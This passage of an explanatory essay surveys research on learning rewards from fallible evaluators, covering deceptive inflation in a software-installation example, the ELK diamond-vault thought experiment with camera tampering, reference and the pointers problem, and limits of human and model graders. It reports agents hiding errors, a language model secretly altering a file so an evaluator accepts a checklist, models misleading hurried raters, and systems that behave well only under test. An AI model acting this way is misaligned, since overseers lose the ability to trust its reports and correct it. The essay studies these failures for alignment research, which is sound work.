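Leaving out the value of Python itself, suppose that NumPy is worth 5, or 4 with a verbose log, that a failure costs 1 and that the chance of success is 50%. The apparent values depend on how far the evaluator trusts that a log without NumPy means a quiet success:

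| Policy | True value | Apparent value, 90% trust | Apparent value, 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy with normal logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When the evaluator's trust is above 30%, her feedback teaches the agent to do nothing and take credit for success. This counts as deceptive inflation. It also counts as overjustification, because the agent gives up true value and the evaluator no longer underrates any of its runs. When her trust is below 30%, her feedback teaches the agent to prove its success with a log she doesn't want.

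Normal logging is the best policy, but it doesn't look best to the evaluator at any level of trust. This is because an agent that stops without trying to install NumPy always leaves the log that might mean success, while an agent that tries sometimes leaves a log that shows a failure.

### Giving the learner the right beliefs

The learner might avoid these errors if it knew the evaluator's belief matrix and used it to interpret her choices. Lang and colleagues tested this in the two installation tasks with a simulated evaluator. They gave the learner her exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct histories, trained a reward for each state and calculated the best policy for those rewards. In each setting, ten training runs all led to the same policy:

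| Task and evaluator | Learner that ignores beliefs | Learner with the correct belief matrix |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Installs with normal logging | Stops (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Stops | Installs with normal logging (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Installs with verbose logging | Installs with normal logging (best) |

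The correct belief matrix led to the best policy in three of the four settings. It didn't help in the first because a successful installation in the CUDA task produces the same log with or without the suffix, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, she makes the same choices whether both are worth 10 or success is worth 0 with normal logging and 20 with the suffix. In the second case, the agent has a strong reason to use the suffix.

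The same ambiguity exists in the second setting, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. Using a correct belief matrix can even lead to a worse policy. Suppose the chance of success is 50% and the evaluator's suspicion is 90%. A learner that ignores her beliefs then chooses normal logging, which is the best policy, but one that uses the correct matrix and happens to settle on the values 0 and 20 would hide errors. Lang and colleagues describe another case in which some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies than ignoring the beliefs would.

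The NumPy task leaves no ambiguity, because the learner can calculate the return for installing Python and stopping from logs that have only one explanation. It takes the return for installing Python and then failing to install NumPy, subtracts the return for failing without Python, and adds the return for doing nothing. It can then use the evaluator's opinion of the log with no mention of NumPy to work out how much a quiet success is worth.

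That last step requires the learner to know how much she trusts the log. If her trust is 10%, stopping has an apparent value of 0.5, and the learner correctly infers that NumPy is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the learner thought her trust was 20%, it would infer 2.5. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the belief matrix causes only a small error in the inferred returns. But the size of the effect depends on the matrix, and at 10% trust, an error of a few percentage points changes the inferred value a great deal.

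These experiments rely on generous assumptions. The learner knew what the evaluator saw, what she believed about it and how she made mistakes, and it had her exact choice frequencies. Lang and colleagues suggest two ways to rely less on a model of her beliefs. Developers could combine feedback on partial records, which is easier to collect, with some feedback on complete ones. In the backup example, feedback on complete logs for some nights would establish what a backup is worth. Alternatively, the evaluator could ask the system about the facts that matter to her, but she would need a way to get accurate answers.

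### A reward model that could not see the food

In an older experiment, it was the evaluator who knew something that the learner did not. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, simulated a robot arm that feeds a patient with a spoon. A program compared pairs of runs using the true reward, which depends partly on how much food reaches the patient's mouth and how much falls on the floor. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained the robot to maximise the reward that the model predicted.

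The robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts when the reward model could observe everything the comparisons depended on, but in only 4.0% when the researchers hid information about the food from the model. In the second case, the robot still brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth, but it spilled the food. The model had given too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth, and some weight to a joint angle and other details unrelated to the true reward.

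The robot could have fed the patient without seeing the food. Another robot, trained directly on the true reward, did so in 99.0% of attempts. The missing information hurt the first robot's performance by distorting the reward model.

Such failures also occur when the reward model can observe all the relevant features, as it could in the paper's main experiment on the same task. The model correctly predicted 97.6% of comparisons it hadn't seen in training, but the robot succeeded in only 60.3% of attempts. The spoon had approached from the front in most training runs, and the model had learned to reward moving it further in the same direction, even behind the patient's head.

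### Beliefs about features

A belief matrix needs a probability for every possible history behind every outcome, which is practical only in tiny examples. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, think it more realistic that people judge a run by a few features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. Their model has three parts:

- Each history has a list of *feature strengths*, which measure how far each feature is really present.
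- The evaluator has a *weight* for each feature, and the true return is the sum of the strengths multiplied by their weights.
- For each outcome she sees, she has a list of believed strengths, and her score is the sum of these multiplied by the same weights.

The learner has the features, their true and believed strengths, and the scores. It calculates the weights from the scores and the believed strengths, then applies those weights to the true strengths.

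Lang and Forré take an example from a 2017 experiment by Dario Amodei and others, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Suppose an evaluator scores such a video 8, believing that the hand took two minutes and grasped the ball, and scores another video −2, believing that the hand took two minutes and missed. The learner can infer that each minute lowers the score by 1 and a grasp raises it by 10. If it has the information that the hand missed in the first video too, it assigns that run a return of −2 instead of 8.

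With only the first video, the learner couldn't have separated the two weights, because a grasp worth 8 and no penalty for time would have fitted just as well. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the feedback leaves no such ambiguity about the return. One way to ensure this is to show the evaluator outcomes varied enough that adding and scaling the lists of strengths she believes in can produce every list possible in the environment.

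The model also applies to an evaluator who sees everything but can't judge it. She may see every line of a mathematical proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct. Because features can describe a whole run, the return doesn't have to be a sum of rewards for single steps.

Later experiments suggest that evaluators' false beliefs also matter outside toy examples. Lang and Forré describe three from 2024:

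- Cloud and others used a simulated overseer that couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. The agent learned to approach the ghost.
- Denison and others found that a language model changed a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that the evaluator wrongly accepted a checklist as complete.
- Wen and others found that language models misled people who had little time or expertise into overrating their answers and programs.

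In the first two experiments, the researchers chose what the evaluator could see, so they knew which of its beliefs were false. But a developer who trains a system on human feedback usually doesn't know which features people use, let alone how strong people believe each feature to be.

Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement that the learner's belief model be exactly right. A model *covers* the true one if it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true one allows. For example, the learner could use a much longer list of features than the evaluator does, as long as one fixed set of formulas turns its features into hers by only adding and scaling them. The same formulas must work both for what happened and for what she believes happened. If the covering model is also complete, the learner can infer the correct returns without knowing which features she uses.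 A longer list makes covering easier but completeness harder, because the feedback then has to determine more weights.

Lang and Forré propose taking the features from large pretrained models. Researchers already use *sparse autoencoders* to translate language models' internal activity into concepts people can interpret, and this translation is also linear. Lang and Forré hope that an adapted model would represent both what happened in a run and what a person would believe after seeing part of it. They call the proposal preliminary and leave the experiments to future work.

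## Which thing in the world the feedback refers to

A learner may have features both for what happened in a run and for what a person would believe about it, but it still has to determine which of them the feedback refers to. The two agree in most runs, so the feedback fits both until someone runs a test that separates them. One more test would often be enough, which makes this problem different from that of facts no test can reveal.

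### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the *predictor*, takes the camera's video so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People judge samples of these predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan it expects them to rate highest. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

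Suppose people approve a run when the video convinces them that the diamond is safe. Their verdicts could be about at least three things:

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Does the camera show a diamond? | Would a viewer conclude that it is there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crooked photo of it over the lens | No | Yes | No |
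| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contain only the first two cases, all three goals receive the same verdicts. Adding the crooked photo rules out "the camera shows a diamond", but "a viewer would conclude that the diamond is there" still fits every verdict a careful viewer could give. Only a perfect fake separates that goal from the intended one, and anyone who judges by the video will label the fake wrongly. Someone who opened the vault could label it correctly. Without that check, adding the fake to the training data makes things worse, because the wrong label favours the viewer-based goal over the intended one.

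Adding more cameras would make a perfect fake harder to produce. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough system might still find a plan that fools every camera.

They would rather use what the predictor has already worked out. If it correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, its calculations must reflect the tampering somewhere. So they add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

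- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether a person would call it "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country".
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

The training data fit both ways of answering questions, just as they fit both goals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* include a proposal to use pairs of worlds with identical video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a hacked camera makes it look safe. The human simulator has to give the same answers for both worlds, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter's answers could also differ because of something irrelevant, such as which computer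 the hacker used.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* takes another approach to distinguishing a diamond that is still there from one that only appears to be. It looks for predictions that the model produces through a different internal process than in normal cases.

Testing the finished system may not settle which goal it adopted either. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a system can pick up signs that it is being tested, and its policy can depend on them, then passing a finite set of behavioural tests shows only that it belongs to a class of policies that behave well under test. Policies in that class can differ from one another anywhere outside the tests.

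### Putnam's permutation argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that this kind of uncertainty affected all language. In a version from 1981, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To interpret a language is to say what each name refers to and which things each predicate applies to, in every possible situation.
2. Take any rearrangement of the things in the world. Let each name refer to the replacement of its old referent, and let each predicate apply to the replacements of the things it used to apply to.
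3. Every sentence then keeps its truth value in every situation. "The diamond is heavy" is true on the new interpretation if the diamond's replacement is among the replacements of the heavy things, which is so exactly when the diamond is among the heavy things. Longer sentences follow by the same steps as in the proof about sameness.
4. Nothing could fix what words refer to except which sentences are true in which situations.
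5. So nothing fixes what words refer to.

For example, swap the diamond with a lamp in the street outside:

| | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "The diamond" refers to | The diamond | The lamp |
| "Is in the vault" applies to the lamp when | The lamp is in the vault | The diamond is in the vault |
| "The diamond is in the vault" is true when | The diamond is in the vault | The diamond is in the vault |

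The rearrangements in earlier sections had to leave the meaning of the vocabulary unchanged, and a rich vocabulary allows few such rearrangements or none. Putnam changes what the words mean to fit the rearrangement, so any rearrangement works and adding words doesn't rule any out.

Swapping what words refer to does little damage to feedback if the meanings of all the words change together. Suppose an evaluator approves the runs that make "the diamond is in the vault" true. On the swapped interpretation, "the diamond" means the lamp, and "in the vault" means a contrived property that the lamp has exactly when the diamond is in the vault. The evaluator therefore approves the same runs, and a system that pursued the swapped goal would guard the diamond. Reinterpreting only some of the words does cause harm. A system that took "the diamond" to mean the lamp but kept the usual meaning of "in the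 vault" would move the lamp into the vault.

Feedback would soon correct that mistake, because it comes through a causal channel. Light travels from the diamond to the camera, and the picture reaches the evaluator, who gives a score. Moving the lamp makes no difference to the score. Putnam's answer to causal theories of reference was that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted too. The philosopher David Lewis replied that a causal theory requires the causal connection to exist, not just that sentences about causes come out true. The camera, for example, responds to light whatever anyone means by "cause".

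According to *External Reference and Residual Magic*, Putnam explained reference through causal chains and direct access to the world. The paper argues that this account still assumes too literal a notion of reference, which his criticism of older theories should have led him to give up.

Whether or not causal theories of reference work in general, causation alone doesn't single out the diamond here, because the light, the pixels and the evaluator's belief also help cause the score. Causation rules out the lamp as what the feedback refers to, but not the picture on the screen or the belief.

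### Natural referents

Lewis rejected premise 4. In papers from 1983 and 1984, he argued that some properties are more *natural* than others, in that they mark real similarities between things. His examples draw on Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but green things resemble each other more than grue things do. On Lewis's view, the right interpretation of a language has the best combination of how well it fits what speakers say and how natural its referents are. Philosophers call this *reference magnetism*, as if natural properties attracted our words.

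*Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* discusses how far naturalness has to extend. Many philosophers accept that some candidate meanings for predicates such as "green" are more natural than others, but they disagree about whether the same is true for logical words such as "there is".

Naturalness rules out the swapped interpretation, since "is the lamp, while the diamond is in the vault" is a poor way to group things. It does less to rule out the interpretation in which the feedback refers to the camera's image, because "the screen shows a diamond" is an ordinary property. Screens that show diamonds resemble each other at least as much as vaults that contain them.

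Shamik Dasgupta raised a deeper objection in 2018. He imagines people who organise their theories around grue and similar properties. They have their own notion of naturalness, on which grue is highly natural and green is not, and they think a good theory uses properties that are natural in their sense. Each community's theories are good only by its own standard. Naturalness can favour our theories only if something makes our standard better than theirs, and Dasgupta doubts that defenders of our standard can say what does.

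The objection is less serious for an evaluator, who needs a learner to favour the properties the evaluator has in mind, whether or not they are natural in some objective sense. A learner that favoured grue would fit all the feedback on emeralds up to 2030 and make no mistake by its own standard, but it would still do the wrong thing afterwards.

### Simplicity

Simplicity could play the part of naturalness in a learner. A developer can penalise complicated reporters during training, so that training selects the simplest one that fits the data. Christiano and colleagues expect this to favour the direct translator at first. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks about the world, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms.

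However, the size of the simulator depends only on the human, while the size of the translator depends on the predictor. Suppose describing the human takes a million bits, and translation takes 100,000 bits for each layer of abstraction between the human's concepts and the predictor's. With five layers, the translator is half the size of the simulator. With eleven layers, say from people down through rigid bodies and molecules to atoms and fields, the translator is larger than the simulator, so a preference for the smaller model favors the simulator.

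Christiano and colleagues think penalising computing time is more promising. The simulator has to reason through a person's view of the world for each question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already calculated. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the lookup may also be slow. In that case, the penalty favours the translator only if the training questions would require a lot of hard reasoning from a simulated person.

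Another idea is to reward reporters that can answer early. The predictor computes where the diamond is before it computes what the camera shows, so a reporter that reads the early steps might have to base its answer on the diamond's location. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief first rigs the camera and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, no viewer will think the diamond is missing, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict the viewer's belief will output "not stolen" before the theft happens.

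All these penalties have the same difficulty as grue. They apply to the description in the learner's terms, which can be complicated even when the description in the evaluator's terms is simple.

### Concepts from pretraining

Language models learn from text before any evaluator gives them feedback. If they have already acquired a concept of a diamond, the feedback may only have to select it. Whether their internal states refer to anything in the world is disputed. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, compares five positions and defends a sixth, that the models can refer both because of how they represent the world and because of their causal links to speakers.

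A language model represents each word as a point in a space with many dimensions, where words with related meanings lie close together. Researchers have found that these arrangements are similar across languages, across models, and between text and images. The arrangements for two languages are sometimes similar enough that researchers can translate words without a dictionary by laying one over the other.

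Philosophers have made an objection like Putnam's to such arguments since 1928. If we may choose which relations count, any two sets of points of the same size have the same structure. Søgaard replies that we can't choose the relations here, because the model's calculations fix how to measure distance. Suppose "cat" and "dog" lie close together and "car" lies equally far from both. If pictures of cats, dogs and cars show the same pattern, "car" has to go with the pictures of cars, although "cat" and "dog" could still be swapped. In a real vocabulary the distances are much less regular, so far fewer swaps leave them unchanged.

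This supports what Søgaard calls *weak* reference, a link between words and some other representation of the world, such as images. *Strong* reference would be a link to the world itself. The difference matters for the vault because matching the word "diamond" to pictures of diamonds doesn't show that the word stands for the stone. A pretrained model probably also represents "a picture of a diamond" separately from "a diamond", so the learner has both concepts and the feedback must still distinguish between them.

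Some philosophers think that ordinary language models don't refer to anything but chatbots do, because chatbots learn from the feedback of people who use words to talk about the world. Søgaard objects that a model might already be so good at conversation that training on feedback changed none of its parameters. The original and the chatbot would then be identical, yet only the chatbot would refer to anything, which he finds absurd. This may not be absurd, since two identical photographs can show different people if those people are twins. But identical models also behave identically, so a difference in reference that comes only from their history can't affect which diamond or picture either one protects.

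Another example from Søgaard is closer to the evaluator's problem. Two models complete "Benny slams the …" with "door". One relies on a link between slamming and doors, the other on a link between Benny and doors. If this is the only such sentence in the training data, both models get a perfect score, but their completions differ when someone else slams something or Benny does something other than slam.

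### The pointers problem

So far, the evaluator's goal has been clear but hard to communicate. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argued that it is hard even to say what a person's goal is about. He models a person as choosing the action with the highest expected value of *u*(*X*), where *X* is everything in the person's model of the world. Most of *X* consists of *latent variables*, which the person infers rather than observes directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness.

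Two facts about *u* are hard to reconcile:

- It depends on how things really are. Someone who hopes that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily wants it to be true, and would get nothing from a false report.
- It depends on things as the person conceives of them. People valued trees and friends long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so the inputs to *u* can't be a physicist's complete description of the world.

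Some of the person's concepts may not refer to anything real. For example, a man might want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe they are, but ghosts don't exist. An AI system trying to help him will make wrong predictions if it uses his model of the world, but a better model may not contain the variable he cares about. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

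Asking people for feedback doesn't avoid this problem. Wentworth imagines a system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they see news reports of a massacre, but they don't notice massacres that never made the news. The system could conclude that they want massacres kept quiet. Asking people to rank the system's actions directly would only help if they could foresee the consequences, and some actions might not fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into the model of someone in the Middle Ages.

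Wentworth doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. An alien with a completely different model of the world could discover the same pattern, so "tree" probably refers to something that both humans and the alien could find.

Naming the variables in English may not settle what the feedback refers to, because a system can understand a word like "happiness" or "tree" in two ways. It might connect the word to the same things in the world as the speaker does, or it might be very good at predicting how the speaker will react to what it does. Today's language models follow most everyday requests as the speaker meant them, but either ability could explain this. When someone asks for the butter, both abilities produce the butter, and the speaker can see that it has arrived. When someone asks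 for a fusion reactor design and will press a reward button on receiving it, a system that can only predict the speaker's reactions can supply a design whose dangers come to light after the button is pressed. The first ability corresponds to the direct translator and the second to the human simulator.

A system can connect every word to the right thing without its goals depending on that thing. Similarly, an alien could learn our concept of happiness through a long conversation and still not care whether anyone is happy. So even if a system represents the right variable, developers still need some way to make the feedback, or whatever else shapes the system's goals, depend on that variable.

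### When the terms of a goal disappear

A goal can also lose its referent after a system has learned it. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*. An *ontology* here is the set of states and things in a model of the world. If an agent's goal refers to items in its old ontology, and the agent adopts a better model without those items, the goal no longer determines which outcomes are good.

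De Blanc suggested translating the goal by matching the behaviour of the old and new models. He described each model as a list of states, with the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another and produces some observation. The agent looks for a translation between old and new states that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. Each new state then gets the value of the old state it translates to, or an average of the values if it translates to several.

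This method works well for someone who tends a stove and wants to keep plenty of caloric in the house. Caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists took heat to be, doesn't exist. But the average energy of molecules changes much as caloric was supposed to when someone lights a fire or opens a window, so the goal carries over to a modern model. The method gives no useful answer for a man whose goal concerns ghosts, because nothing in a modern model behaves like a ghost. He could drop his goal or come to care about the memory of the dead, and the goal doesn't determine which.

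Symmetry in the old model can also make the agent seek what it used to avoid. If two states behave exactly alike but have different values, a translation that swaps them is just as good as one that doesn't. In the vault example, suppose the old model had no state for perfect tampering, and the new one has both "diamond safe" and "diamond gone, camera faked". If both lead to the same observations after every action in the old model, they both translate to the old "diamond safe" and get the same value.

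Christiano and colleagues doubt that a revolution in physics is the most likely source of such mismatches. They worry more that a system's internal concepts will be messy, as much of what happens inside language models already seems to be, and will not correspond neatly to ours. De Blanc ended by suggesting research on how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

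### Does reward specify a goal?

All this assumes that feedback tells a system what to aim for. Alex Turner once made the same assumption in an argument about expressiveness, and later gave it up. In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019), he considered rewards that depend only on what an agent's camera currently shows. Even if a wise person studied each image for as long as necessary before scoring it, the score couldn't be right, because many states of the world produce the same image. A black image might mean that night has fallen or that everyone is dead.

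Turner concluded that one can't tell whether a reward is good without knowing the environment. A reward for blue pixels might make an agent look for blue objects, or it might make the agent show itself a blue screen forever. In the discussion under the post, he made a stronger claim about the limits of what rewards can express if they only add up the camera's colour values with fixed weights. He thought that every such reward, except the one that is always zero, would lead to disaster if a perfect reward-maximiser pursued it, so choosing the weights more carefully wouldn't help.

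He made exceptions for agents that observe everything and for evaluators who judge whole sequences of images. A sequence rules out many innocent mistakes, but two worlds that produce the same sequence must still get the same score.

By 2022 Turner had come to think the post rested on a misconception, and he has since marked it as no longer endorsed. In common training methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If someone presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot may learn that the button exists without caring about it, just as a robot trained in a blue room needn't want blue walls. Training selects for high reward, but equally for anything that always accompanies it. On this view, reward shapes a system's goals but doesn't describe them, so it makes little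 sense to look for a reward that would be safe to maximise.

Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly. It doesn't cover a system like the one in the vault, which searches for plans with a high predicted rating and so does aim at the rating. In 2025 he added that language models may already have thoughts about reward from pretraining, which later training could strengthen. He considers the question empirical.

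De Font Reaulx's 2026 slides present a third view, which treats rewards as evidence. In the standard model, the agent learns from the reward and also tries to maximise it. In this alternative, a hidden quantity determines what is valuable, and each reward is an observation that helps the agent estimate that quantity. Other evidence can also change the estimate. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading "600 calories", without having tasted it.

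A proof that no reward of a given kind expresses a preference means something different under each of the three views. For a system that plans to maximise reward, it means that no such reward can make the system rank its options by that preference, however well it plans. For a system that reward merely shapes, the proof doesn't exclude success. The system might come to protect the diamond because its habits happen to be about diamonds, even though the rewards fit a picture equally well. The evaluator's scores wouldn't explain that success, because they didn't favour the diamond over the picture. If rewards are evidence, the proof concerns what that evidence leaves open, which the agent has to fill in from its prior beliefs and other sources of information. For example, an agent that read a report of the theft could lower its estimate of a run that the evaluator had scored highly.

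## How human raters, tests and model graders differ from the formal evaluator

The evaluator in the proofs never makes mistakes and can judge outcomes forever. Developers have to rely on people, test suites and other AI models, which see and return different things:

| Channel | What it sees | What it can distinguish | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| People comparing answers | A request and two finished answers | Any difference that people notice and care about | Which answer is better |
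| Automatic tests | What a program does on chosen inputs, or a final answer | Whether each result matches the expected one | Usually one pass or fail |
| A model with a rubric | The request, the answer, a list of written criteria and sometimes the steps | Whatever the criteria mention and the model can recognise | A verdict on each criterion, or a total score |

Unlike the formal evaluator, human raters, tests and model graders make mistakes and give only a finite number of verdicts. But developers can also describe what they want in words, which the formal evaluator could not do.

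### Running out of verdicts

A yes-or-no comparison at best halves the number of rankings that are still possible. Ten outcomes have 10! = 3,628,800 rankings without ties. Since 21 answers can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 rankings, the evaluator needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. For 1,000 outcomes, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 8,530 comparisons if each one is chosen well, while comparing every pair would take 499,500.

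Finding only the best of 1,000 outcomes takes fewer comparisons than ranking them all. It takes 999, because every other outcome has to lose at least once. But a chatbot that could use any of 10,000 words in each of 20 positions would have 10⁸⁰ possible answers, so nobody can rank them one by one. The result then depends almost entirely on how the learner generalizes from the few answers that were judged.

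Finite feedback also makes it hard to tell how strong a preference is. Under the Boltzmann model, Customer B, who valued the hall nine points above the porch, would pick the porch by mistake about once in 8,100 comparisons. After 100 comparisons she has almost certainly picked the hall every time, and so has a customer who values it 20 points higher. It would take a very long series of comparisons to tell the two customers apart.

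### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about a designer's preferences a reward function must contain to be safe. In their model, the designer has a true reward function over outcomes and must send the agent a message about it without knowing which outcomes the environment will allow. The agent builds a proxy reward function from the message, learns how its environment works, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

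To define safety, Marklund and colleagues compare two uninformed agents. One is an untrained robot that moves at random, falls over and does little harm. The other is a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward and might change the world in terrible ways. They set the safety threshold *V*† between the average true rewards of these two agents and call anything below it catastrophic.

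Suppose the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and don't depend on what the environment allows. An agent that maximises the proxy can then stay at or above the threshold, on average, only if

bits ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V*† ‖ *q*)

- *Bits* is the information that the proxy carries about the true reward. A message of fixed length can't be shorter than this.
- *p* is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over environments, for whichever outcome has the highest chance.
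- *q* is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated reward function, plus half the standard deviation.
- *D*(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)). It measures how far a coin with probability *a* of heads differs from one with probability *b*.

Their simplest case, which doesn't need the standard deviation, shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe and worth 1, and the others are worth 0. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the environment will allow only one group. The agent will choose the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group, so the designer has to set the top-ranked outcome in every group. Making half of these top-ranked outcomes safe takes *D*(½ ‖ 1/100), or about 2.3 bits, per group, for a total of 2.3 million bits.

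The independence assumption is doubtful because it implies that approving one patient's painless recovery gives no evidence that the next patient's would be approved. Under this assumption, the designer is like the customer who could only list verdicts on particular photographs, with no features that carry over to new ones.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known kinds and all outcomes of a kind have the same value. Here *p* is the chance of attaining any outcome of a given kind. They argue that generalising this way is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If all outcomes of a kind are always attainable together, the kind is no easier to attain than a single outcome.

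But a doctor usually has several ways to bring about a painless recovery and needs only one. Suppose a kind contains three million outcomes, each attainable with a chance of 1 in a million, independently of the others. The agent can then attain at least one of them about 95% of the time, so 1/*p* falls from a million to about 1. This reduction depends on the doctor being indifferent between outcomes of the same kind. If some painless recoveries involve a treatment she would have rejected, the features omit a difference that matters.

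Marklund and colleagues also suggest that, for an agent that maintains software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a safe reward would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the number of bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a million is safe, it takes about 20 bits, even if describing the whole outcome would take terabytes. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare, which the theorem doesn't establish.

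The bound applies to a reward function that the designer fixes in advance. In the example with a million groups, an evaluator who waits until the available group is known needs only about 6.6 bits to point to a safe outcome. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on such continuing feedback, including agents that ask about outcomes they are unsure of. Such feedback works only if the evaluator can answer before the harm happens. They prove that, under a mild condition, a proxy with very little information can improve on the uninformed policies if the agent optimises it weakly enough.

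### Choosing well without knowing the whole preference

A learner doesn't always have to discover the evaluator's entire preference. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, consider a system that generates several answers to a request and has to pick an acceptable one. It trains on sample requests, each with a batch of answers correctly labeled as acceptable or unacceptable to the evaluator. They assume that the evaluator's rule for accepting answers belongs to a known class of rules, and that every answer has at least a fixed chance of being acceptable.

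Whether the system can learn to choose well depends on a number that Hanneke and colleagues call the *alignment dimension* of the class. The class *shatters* a list of requests, each with a pair of possible answers, if for every way of picking one winner from each pair, some rule in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list that the class shatters. They prove that, for any required accuracy, finitely many training samples are enough if and only if the alignment dimension is finite.

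For example, suppose a courier serves an unlimited number of addresses and can leave each parcel in the hall or on the porch:

| What the courier knows in advance | Alignment dimension | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The hall is always acceptable, and the porch may or may not be | 0 | Yes |
| Exactly one place is acceptable, depending only on whether it is raining | 2 | Yes |
| Exactly one place is acceptable at each address, with no pattern | Infinite | No |

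In the first row, the courier needs no feedback. The courier chooses the hall if it is among the options. If every option in a large batch is the porch, the porch is very probably acceptable, since the batch should contain something acceptable. The courier never learns which customers accept the porch, so the preference remains unidentified, but that does no harm.

In the second row, the dimension is 2 because the rule for rain and the rule for dry weather can each pick either winner, independently of the other. Any longer list fails because it includes two addresses with the same weather, which must have the same winner. In the third row, the winner at each address is independent of the others, so knowing the winners at any finite number of addresses doesn't determine the winner at the next.

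The learner is first trained to tell an acceptable answer from an unacceptable one when it sees them side by side. It then compares every pair of answers in a new batch and picks the one with the most wins. Suppose a batch has three acceptable answers and seven unacceptable ones, and the learner judges every mixed pair correctly. Each acceptable answer beats all seven unacceptable ones, while each unacceptable answer can beat only the other six unacceptable ones. The answer with the most wins is therefore acceptable, however the learner judges pairs of the same kind.

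Fixing a list of approved answers before seeing the batch can fail. Hanneke and colleagues give an example that is like choosing a dose for a patient who tolerates every dose up to some unknown level. If a batch contains a tolerable dose, the smallest dose in it is tolerable, so the doctor can choose that one. But a rule that approves or rejects doses in advance, based on other patients, may approve both doses in a batch of two or reject both, and then it gives no reason to choose the smaller one.

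Caution doesn't always work either. Suppose the hall is acceptable at every address except one unknown address, where only the porch is certain to be acceptable. At a new address, neither place is acceptable under every rule that is still possible, so a courier who insists on certainty can't choose, even though always choosing the hall would be wrong at one address at most.

A finite alignment dimension therefore removes the need to identify the whole preference or to judge every outcome. The theorem still assumes correct labels, yes-or-no rewards and a true rule within the class. It can't show that a developer has chosen the right class.

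### Raters who err and disagree

Random mistakes mostly make feedback slower. A rater who is wrong 10% of the time provides at most about 0.53 bits per comparison, so reliably ranking ten outcomes takes around 41 comparisons or more. If raters' mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three such raters is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. But if all the raters overrate long answers, adding more raters makes the majority vote repeat that mistake more consistently.

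Disagreement causes a different problem. Suppose 100 customers never make mistakes and have these values for a delivery:

| | Hall | Porch |
|---|---|---|
| 60 customers | 5 | 6 |
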